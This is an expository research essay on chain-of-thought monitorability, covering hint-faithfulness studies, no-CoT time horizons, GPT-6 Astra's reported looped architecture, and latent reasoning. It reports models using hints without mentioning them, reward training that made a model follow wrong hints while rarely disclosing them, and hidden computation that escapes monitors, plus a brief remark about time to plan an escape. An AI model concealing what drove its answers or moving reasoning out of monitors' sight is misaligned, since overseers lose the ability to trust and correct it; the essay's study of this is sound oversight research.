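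Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues then changed 20% of the numbers on one side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. When the changes came after the boundary, the model could still read the intact first part, which was enough for the answer.

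The text after the boundary often contains checks and expressions of doubt. They didn't change these answers, but researchers can identify the boundary only afterwards, because it depends on the final answer. In other runs, the model was confident of one answer and later changed it. Those texts averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306. When a check starts, neither the model nor a reader can rule out that it will find an error.

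Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that a question's difficulty affects how much earlier a model's final answer can be predicted from its hidden states than from its written reasoning. They trained probes to predict the answer from the hidden states of two large reasoning models, and had another language model predict it from the written text alone. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes were accurate almost from the first sentences, while the text revealed the answer much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

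How difficult a question is depends on the model, so a small model can need written reasoning to answer a question that a large model can answer without it. On the recall test, probes could predict the answer of the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) early in its reasoning. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

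Scalena and colleagues partly disagree. In their tests, the boundary's position depended more on the type of model than on the task. This may be partly because they left out every question the model could answer immediately. That removed the easiest questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the clearest cases of unnecessary reasoning.

### When the deciding factor is missing from the text

Reasoning can also be long and plausible without mentioning what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that the model depended on what it wrote.

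Using such a hint takes very little computation, because the model only has to copy a letter from the prompt. Anthropic notes that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore used harder hints in a follow-up, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It chose mathematics problems that the models could not solve on their own and hid each answer in a puzzle. One hint gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a line of Latin text. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

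METR first measured how often each model could solve the hint by itself without writing out any reasoning. It then examined 21,272 runs with hints that the models could almost never solve this way. In all but three, the model wrote out the main steps of solving the hint or mentioned using it. The three exceptions may have been labelling errors.

METR's criterion is less strict than Anthropic's. A text meets it by working through the sum in the hint, even if the model claims that the numbers came from a dream. Anthropic's criterion requires the model to mention the hint, and by that standard the models were unreliable even on hard hints. So if a model cannot do a calculation in one pass, we can expect its text to contain the intermediate results, but not necessarily an accurate account of where they came from. Similarly, when a model predicts the consequences of an action, we can expect it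 to write down the intermediate states when it needs them, but it might not write down its reason for choosing the action.

Reasoning models usually write their working first and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the working mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. The explanation a user reads is therefore an unreliable record of what the model wrote while solving the problem.

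### What training teaches a model to write

Language models first learn to write reasoning by imitation. For a question x and an example solution with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training raises

Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

which is the total log-probability of the example's tokens. Each token counts in the same way, whether it helps the model find the answer or is only there for style. People who write solutions also leave out what they can do in their heads and the attempts that failed. A model trained on such texts learns to leave them out too, even if it needs those steps itself.

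Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. In a simple version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then changes the weights in the direction

(R − b) Σ_t ∇ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the average reward, and ∇ is the direction that makes the token more likely. All the tokens in a successful attempt become more probable, and all those in a failed attempt become less so. If attempts that include the line "47 × 6 = 282" succeed more often than attempts without it, the model learns to write that line, whether or not a person would have written it.

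Imitation can work just as well if the examples contain the right steps. Zhu and colleagues taught a model long multiplication this way, but they had worked out in advance what it should write. Dziri and colleagues had trained GPT-3 on similar written steps in 2023. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones.

Dalton's study allows a more direct comparison, because the developers of Olmo 3 published the model after each stage of training. The first stage is imitation, the second trains the model to prefer the better of two responses, and the third is reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Dalton tested all three versions on two-, four- and six-digit addition. After reinforcement learning, the model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with written reasoning than without it. The earlier versions did not gain significantly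 from writing, but the last version's gain was not significantly different from the first's.

Dalton then had each version of the model answer after reading the other versions' reasoning. All three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning than with the earlier versions', and they did about equally well when they read the same text. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the model's written reasoning more than its ability to use that reasoning. However, the versions may have copied an answer from the text, as in Garcia's tests, instead of calculating one from it.

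Probes could read the carries from the hidden states equally well after the first and last stages, so the later training did not make this information easier to find. Dalton could not reliably change an answer by changing a carry in the hidden states, so the model may not use the carries in the form that the probes detected. Still, the results fit the argument in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that models often have the necessary mechanisms before reinforcement learning, and that this training mainly teaches models when to use them.

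Depending more on written steps doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. After the second stage, Olmo's predictions were about as sensitive to the lines with carries as they were after the third, but its accuracy did not improve to match. If a model depends on its text, a mistake in that text can also make its answer wrong. The results come from one small model and a simple task. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because each stage used different data as well as a different method.

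Models can also learn useful habits by imitating reasoning that reinforcement learning produced. Jia and Mu tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On a broad set of hard reasoning tasks, an altered step led it to a wrong answer in 16.8% of cases, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama. Jia and Mu attribute the lower rate to a stronger habit of checking earlier steps. This habit makes written reasoning more useful, but also makes the answer depend less on any single line.

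Rewarding correct answers does not discourage unnecessary text unless training also penalizes length, which may be one reason models keep writing after the answer has stopped changing. It also does not encourage a model to write down something it can use without writing. Anthropic expected reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems to make Claude rely more on its written reasoning, and so mention hints more often. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

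## How much models solve without written reasoning

A small model may have to write out a calculation that a large one can do in a single pass. Researchers compare models on one scale by estimating their no-CoT time horizon, the time people need for tasks that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. A model with a three-minute horizon solves about half of the tasks that take people three minutes when it has to answer at once.

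### From accuracy to minutes

METR introduced time horizons for AI agents that can reason in writing as much as they like. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied the method to immediate answers. The evaluator stops the model from writing anything before its answer, records which tasks it solves, and assigns each task the time a person would take. A logistic curve then relates success to time:

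p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person t minutes. The fitted parameters are h and k. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half, and k determines how fast success declines on longer tasks. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, the predicted success rate is 9% if k is 1 and 24% if k is 0.5.

Greenblatt tested models on fairly easy competition mathematics and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes without written reasoning, with horizons doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, this time with reasoning, by judging how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Greenblatt found these estimates roughly reasonable but would have preferred to correct them with measurements of real people.

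*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) extended the approach to 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. The 14 models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.5, which had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Doubling times in separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days.

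METR's horizons for software tasks, where models can reason in writing, had doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from models reasoning in writing rather than doing more in one forward pass.

They also measured difficulty by the length of a model's reasoning instead of by human times. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and they used the length of its shortest successful reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and this number of tokens had doubled every 437 days. Taking the shortest of several attempts removes some repetition and unnecessary checking. But a written solution also puts independent steps one after another, such as the sums of 66 different pairs, so 1,500 tokens may contain far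 fewer steps that have to happen in sequence.

### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.5

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied 37 of these benchmarks to Astra. The table compares Astra's accuracy with GPT-5.5's. The last column gives the horizon for each benchmark alone, if Astra's results on it varied enough to fit a curve.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
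|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 5.7 min |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% | – |
| Multi-step lookup | 63% | 100% | – |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 min |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 min |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 s |
| Hash | 4% | 20% | 1.5 min |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 min |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 s |

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Tower of London is a planning test where the solver moves balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. KenKen is a number puzzle like sudoku with added arithmetic conditions.

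Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average gain was 19.5 percentage points. The gains were very uneven. Astra followed lookups of up to ten steps without an error but failed most sudoku and KenKen puzzles. In these puzzles, each number restricts many others, and people usually solve them by trying a number and seeing whether it leads to a contradiction.

Some of the difference between the two models' scores could be due to the wording of their prompts. The evaluators told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and had to give its answer as the first token, which helped to suppress reasoning. The scores for GPT-5.5 came from the earlier study, which used other prompts. The evaluators ran Astra at its low reasoning setting instead of switching reasoning off, but the system reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 answers in the tests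 that included filler.

In a separate measurement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a jump of similar size. It estimated Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results, along with the institute's warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. That would inflate the figure for mathematics, but it is less likely to explain large gains on so many different kinds of task.

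OpenAI says that, compared with earlier models, Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without a chain of thought. These include tasks where the model must answer immediately with a number, so it cannot reason in the answer or in calls to other software instead. The company calls this ability concerning because it leaves less text for a monitor to read, and it had no plans to let users turn off Astra's reasoning.

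In 31 of the 37 benchmarks, the answer is a single token, so the model has to do all the work in one forward pass over the prompt. The other six ask for longer outputs, such as a computer program, which let the model write useful intermediate results. For example, early lines of a program can record decisions that later lines depend on. The estimates of Astra's overall horizon below therefore use only the 31 short-answer benchmarks, except where stated.

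### Ten imaginary benchmarks

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. Scores this high make the fitted curve less reliable. If a model solves every question in one benchmark, however long the questions take people, but fails short puzzles in another, the time people need no longer predicts much about whether the model succeeds. The curve becomes almost flat, and its 50% point can end up nearly anywhere.

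For Astra, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with k at only 0.276. According to this curve, Astra would solve 80% of tasks that take a person one minute and 20% of tasks that take about 380 hours. When the evaluators repeated the fit on thousands of random resamples, the horizon ranged from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the collection.

To get a usable estimate, the evaluators added ten imaginary benchmarks, each with 500 questions that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes (interval 8 minutes to 1 hour). Including the benchmarks with longer outputs raised it to about 25 minutes. When the evaluators instead left out every benchmark on which Astra's performance did not vary, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards many of Astra's best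 results. Overall, they judged that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

A commenter on the post objected that the upper end of this range comes from assuming zero success. Based on the real data, the commenter would not have been surprised if Astra solved 60% of two-to-four-hour tasks. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and we can only say that it would be above 8 minutes.

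The evaluators replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so there must be long tasks that it always fails. That is very likely true, but it doesn't determine how many such tasks belong in a representative collection, and the estimate depends heavily on that number. The median estimate is between 1.1 and 1.6 hours with one imaginary benchmark, depending on how long its tasks are, and between 13 and 28 minutes with twenty. The lower end of the interval is much more stable, staying between 6 and 11 minutes in all 24 combinations the evaluators tried. The objection therefore mainly affects the claim that Astra's horizon is below an hour.

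The horizon for 80% success is also fairly stable, at 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them. Even if Astra solves half of all 20-minute tasks in a single pass, it reaches 80% success only on tasks that take people about a minute. A plan that depends on several correct predictions in a row needs a much higher success rate than 50% on each.

### A forecast overtaken within months

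Ward and colleagues had projected from the trend up to GPT-5.5 that the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra passed the 2028 figure in September 2026, even at the bottom of its estimated range of 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to that range would have taken roughly two and a half to four years.

The horizons are weak evidence that the trend has broken, because the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes and contains the whole range for Astra. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of benchmarks and the human times, which affect both models in similar ways. Comparing the models directly on the same questions avoids much of it. For example, the increase from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't depend on estimates of how long the puzzles take people.

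One model can't show whether horizons will now grow faster or whether Astra was a single jump. That depends partly on how much of the gain came from running layers more than once, and partly on how quickly ordinary pretraining improves. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)))

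Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain architectural changes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with reasoning ability without a chain of thought, and asks all leading developers to publish both figures for their models.

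Pretraining may explain the connection. The model has to predict every token of a given text without first writing notes of its own, so any useful computation that fits into the available layers lowers perplexity. But knowledge also lowers perplexity, and a model that has memorized more facts and standard results will do better on questions it must answer immediately. A correlation between the two scores therefore doesn't separate the effect of computation from that of knowledge.

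### What a human minute measures

A 15-minute time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do the equivalent of 15 minutes of a person's silent thinking, because a person's time on a task includes reading, remembering, trying approaches that fail, and doing independent pieces of work one after another. For example, a person needs several minutes to check a list of 300 numbers for a particular property, but a transformer can check all of them in the same layer. Following a ball through 20 swaps takes a person less than a minute, even though each swap acts on the result of the one before.

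Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics, but Greenblatt had found it near chance on four-hop questions, which someone who knew the facts could answer in much less time. When a consequence depends on a long chain of events, the length of the chain may therefore be a better measure of its difficulty for a model than the time a person would need.

Opaque serial depth measures the available sequential steps more directly. Redwood Research expects it to double only every three to four years, while the horizon had been doubling every year. Most of the growth in horizons up to GPT-5.5 therefore probably came from better use of the layers, more parallel work and more stored knowledge, rather than from more sequential steps.

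A model can also recall what a person has to derive. A contestant may spend five minutes proving that a certain sum has a simple formula, while a model that has seen the formula many times only has to recall it and substitute the values. This is a legitimate shortcut, and a model can use the same knowledge in real tasks, but the model hasn't done five minutes' worth of reasoning. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, though many others depend mostly on reasoning.

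The human times are uncertain too. Ward and colleagues had data from people for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. Overestimating all the times by a factor of two would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. Errors that differ between easy and hard tasks matter more, because they change the shape of the curve. The growth rate stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, so Claude's estimates don't seem to have created the trend.

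Their standard also differs from Greenblatt's. They asked how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper, while Greenblatt's times are for competitors in an exam that forbids calculators. With a calculator, a person can do a four-digit multiplication in a few seconds, but the model still has to do the whole calculation itself. The similar results of 3 and 3.5 minutes are therefore weaker evidence for each other than they seem.

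The horizons may also be too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so the format is unfamiliar to them, and better prompts might raise their scores, as filler tokens did for Astra in mathematics. Ward and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what models could work out without visible reasoning, and do not suggest that models are deliberately hiding their reasoning.

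They think three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for complex long-term plans. Some readers of the Astra results went further, and one argued that even four minutes would give a person plenty of time to think about how to escape. The argument depends on a minute of mathematics being equivalent to a minute of planning, and Astra's results on separate benchmarks contradict that. Its horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, but only a little over a minute on chess puzzles and 17 seconds on the Tower of London puzzle, where the solver has to work out what each move makes possible next.

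## What changes when layers are run more than once

Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it produces a token. This design may account for part of Astra's improvement over earlier models.

### The same facts in every loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers (P) first turn the text x into hidden states e. A core of four layers (R) then runs r times, and two final layers (C) turn the result into token probabilities p:

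e = P(x)

s_0 = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

In every loop, the core receives its previous output together with e, which keeps the calculation tied to the text. The random start encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight layers.

All positions in a prompt go through each loop at the same time, and attention within the loop works as usual. Redwood Research calculates the depth of a looped model as the depth of one loop times the number of loops, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 separate layers.

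The two designs differ in how they can use stored facts. Suppose the core of a looped model stores the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine", that his spouse was Yoko Ono and that she was born in Tokyo. To complete "The birthplace of the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model can identify Lennon in the first loop, Ono in the second and Tokyo in the third. Each fact can be in any of the core's layers, because they all run again in the next loop. So 60 layers run twice can look up every fact in them twice, while 120 separate layers can do so only if training has stored each fact twice.

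Zhang and colleagues' experiment with shared weights was a small version of looping, because giving both halves of a model the same weights is the same as running one half twice. A large model won't necessarily complete exactly one lookup per loop. A short block of layers may need several loops for one lookup, while a long block may complete two lookups in one loop.

### What more loops added in Huginn

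Geiping and colleagues trained their model with a random number of loops, averaging 32, so that it could work with different amounts of computation. Their first two attempts failed. In one, the hidden states at all positions became almost identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the output of the previous loop and predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32. A design that allows extra loops doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use them.

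The third attempt worked. The table shows the model's accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives 25%. The two ARC sets are unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 38.2% |

Accuracy on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, stopped rising at 16 loops. On ARC-Challenge, the hardest of the three, it was still rising at 32. Extra loops helped most on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Huginn solved almost none of them with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the grader treated answer format. The model also wrote out its reasoning on this test, so the loops supplemented written steps instead of replacing them.

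Using scores at very low loop counts as the baseline exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model almost never trained with so few loops. Geiping and colleagues therefore trained a twin that ran the same layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 9% to 10% of the word problems and the twin about 2%. On SciQ, the scores were closer, at 81% and 73%. But the looped model ran 132 layers per token and the twin only eight, so this comparison shows the value of more computation and doesn't show whether looping is better than adding layers.

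*SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models more fairly, using models with the same number of parameters and about the same computation per token. The looped models needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. This is a modest general advantage, but average text prediction quality may be a poor measure of how well a model handles long chains of reasoning.

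Looping lets a model reuse its facts but gives it no extra room to store them. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, Huginn scored 38.2% without help and 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters and five times as much training text, went from 46.2% to 53.4%, so its lead shrank by almost half. Huginn also benefited from more loops when its prompt was longer. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 with one solved example, and after 32 with 25 or more examples.

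However, the number of loops is a poor measure of reasoning steps. Geiping and colleagues let the model stop as soon as two successive loops gave nearly the same token probabilities. It averaged 3.5 more loops per token on moral-scenario questions than on high-school mathematics, which hardly matches how many steps a person would need for each.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The claim that Astra loops comes from The Information, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) and related reporting in early September. The Information described a technique similar to Huginn's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay published a day after the first report.

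Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the "depth of the computation graph" of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The statement about limited looping implies that Astra loops to some extent, but the statement about depth alone would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. The system card's description of Astra's data and training doesn't mention looping.

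OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so the statement gives only a ratio, not an absolute depth. If GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra both count as present frontier models, Sol could have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra twice GPT-4's depth, so Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that one pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's. That is similar to published models. ByteDance's Ouro uses four loops, and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie uses two. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. Such a model is possible, since Huginn works with 64 loops after training with an average of 32. But other looped models become unpredictable beyond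 the number of loops they trained with, so we can't assume that Astra would benefit from more.

### Longer chains without writing

Subramani's multi-hop test shows most clearly what Astra can do in sequence. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model. The prompts instructed the model to give its answer as the first token, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

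One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a capital city's airport is named after. In the longest version, the model has to find this capital by identifying Einstein's birth city, the longest river there, and the last national capital downstream. Shorter versions supply some of these steps.

| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
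|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Subramani estimates that when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, Astra's limit is roughly four to five hops and Sol's is two to three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Neither model ever decoded a message in a cipher that it had to work out from one example.

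The limit is only approximate. Subramani selected the most instructive prompts for the main results, and wasn't sure whether the hop counts in the charts were off by one. The table also suggests that performance depends on more than the number of hops. Adding the step from Ulm to the Danube lowered Astra's score by 8 points, while adding the step from Einstein to Ulm lowered it by 42, though these differences are imprecise with only 20 to 50 runs per version.

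A second test used calculations instead of facts. The prompt gave starting values for four variables, then a list of updates such as "b = b − d", each of which could depend on earlier ones. The model had to immediately give the final value of one variable. The list length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

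The test's author then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation without carrying out every step. For example, dividing small whole numbers often gives 0 or 1, which is easy to guess. Two new versions of the test removed the most obvious shortcuts. One used only swaps, and the other used only addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or. All models did worse on these, but Astra still solved chains about three times as long as the other models could.

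In the version with swaps, which works like a shell game, a model that combines swaps in pairs needs fewer than two extra rounds to handle a list three times as long, so tripling the length doesn't necessarily require tripling the depth. The arithmetic version is a better test of sequential steps, because the combined effect of several arithmetic updates is harder to describe.

These chains are also much longer than the four or five hops in Subramani's test, probably in part because of the order of the text. Each update depends only on lines above it, so the model can start calculating at the early lines and attention can carry the results forward. In "the capital on the longest river flowing through the birth city of Albert Einstein", the chain starts from Einstein, who is named last, so the model has only the final few positions for all the lookups.

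### When a later token reads a late loop

So far, each token has had a fixed number of loops, which limits the depth of the model's computation between written tokens. A memory-saving technique can remove that limit.

In a looped model, the hidden states differ from loop to loop, so the software normally stores separate keys and values for each loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that memory then grows in proportion to the number of loops. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried giving each token only k slots. Loop i reads and writes slot i mod k, so later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. With four slots, Huginn did no worse on a conversation benchmark. But the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, found that sharing one cache between the two loops made the model worse, and released it with separate caches.

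Suppose a model runs ten loops with five slots, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop from that slot. The model can build on this result for five more loops, then store the outcome in the same slot for the token after that. Each token adds about five loops to the longest chain, which reaches about 500 loops after 100 tokens, although no token goes through more than ten. Geiping and colleagues mention that sharing slots makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

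In such a model, information could pass from late stages of the computation back to early ones without being written as text. The model would still have to produce tokens to gain depth, but these could be a row of dots, with the reasoning held in the stored keys and values.

Nothing public shows that Astra works this way. OpenAI has not described how Astra stores keys and values, or said whether "depth of the computation graph" refers to one token or to a whole answer. Pachocki's statement rules out chains that grow with the text only if the phrase refers to a whole answer.

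The two tests of hidden chains are weak evidence for cache sharing. Software normally processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so loop 1 finishes at every position before loop 6 produces any results. Early loops can then use results from late loops only once the model starts generating tokens, and in both tests it had to answer immediately. Cache sharing could explain those results only if OpenAI's system processed prompts one token at a time, which would be slow.

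### Looping, better pretraining or familiar questions

OpenAI favours a more general explanation, that its models need less written reasoning because pretraining has improved (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Subramani objects that better pretraining doesn't explain how Astra completes more hops, since a more intelligent model still has to retrieve the facts one after another.

However, better pretraining could produce gains by storing facts at more depths, shortening each lookup to fewer layers, or teaching the model to combine steps in parallel. Large gains had also occurred before Astra. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4 on Greenblatt's two-hop questions. Gemini's depth isn't public, but open-weight models had grown only slowly in depth over the same period.

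AISI warned that Astra might have already seen some of the competition mathematics problems. Prior exposure is a less likely explanation for Subramani's results. Subramani had suspected it too, until Astra answered questions that Subramani had just made up. Astra could not have memorized the answers to those, but OpenAI could still have trained it on many questions of the same form.

The case for looping rests partly on how much extra depth seems to help. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from experiments on open-weight models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six. GPT-5.5's horizon would rise from 3 minutes to 19, which is within the likely range for Astra. The essay warns that these experiments had several confounders and that extra loops probably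 help less than extra layers. We also don't know whether Astra is twice as deep as GPT-5.5. But the calculation shows that depths "within a factor of two" of each other may give very different time horizons.

Astra's scores on separate benchmarks only partly fit this explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra improved greatly over GPT-5.5 on multi-step lookup and causal reasoning, but by only 10 points on crosswords, which depend heavily on recall and left plenty of room for improvement. But Astra also gained 25 points on graduate-level science questions and only 6 on sudoku, where many steps depend on earlier ones.

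Looping probably contributed to the longer chains of recalled facts. The questions were new, and looping helps with the known problem that a fact may be stored in a layer that has already run. For mathematics, the three explanations are much harder to separate. OpenAI could test them by running Astra with fewer loops or by comparing it with a matching unlooped model trained on the same data, but it has published neither test. Redwood Research also says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, though it notes that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

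### Passing vectors forward instead of words

A looped transformer still has to choose a token before it moves on to a new position. In latent chain of thought, the model skips this choice for several steps and uses the last hidden state as the input for the next position. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method, Coconut. The hidden state returns to the first layer, as a written token would, but it carries thousands of numbers, while a token carries about 17 bits.

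Depth then grows with the number of hidden steps. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 by Redwood Research's method, so if it passed on six vectors in a row, the depth of that stretch would be nearly 12,000. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that, unlike loops, these hidden steps take up space in the context, as written steps do.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use the vectors in stages. The model first learned to write out its solutions, and training then replaced the written steps with vectors, starting from the first. On school-level word problems, GPT-2 solved about 34% with vectors, 43% with written reasoning and 17% when it answered immediately. On ProsQA, a test that requires finding a path through a network of invented categories, it reached 97% with vectors and 78% with written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggested that a vector can represent several possible next steps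 at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

One of their control experiments casts doubt on this explanation. They kept the same gradual training but replaced the vectors with identical pause tokens, which carry no result from the last layer back to the first. Accuracy on ProsQA was still about 97%, so the gradual training and the extra positions were evidently enough for that task. The vectors did help on the word problems, where the version with pause tokens solved only 24%.

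Latent look-ahead training gives each vector a more specific training target. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), the model pauses at chosen points in a text and feeds its hidden state back several times. It learns to predict the text's next token from the first resulting vector, the token after that from the second, and so on. The method did better than ordinary training on mazes, sudoku and ProsQA, in which an early choice can turn out to be wrong several steps later. Training to predict later tokens encourages the model to encode future text in the vectors, but doesn't force it to compute each step from the one before.

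Recent studies disagree about whether such vectors contain real intermediate steps, and the answer seems to depend on the task and its length. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's vectors changed its answers very little, while disturbing written reasoning changed them much more. It also found that the model often relied on shortcuts in the test data.

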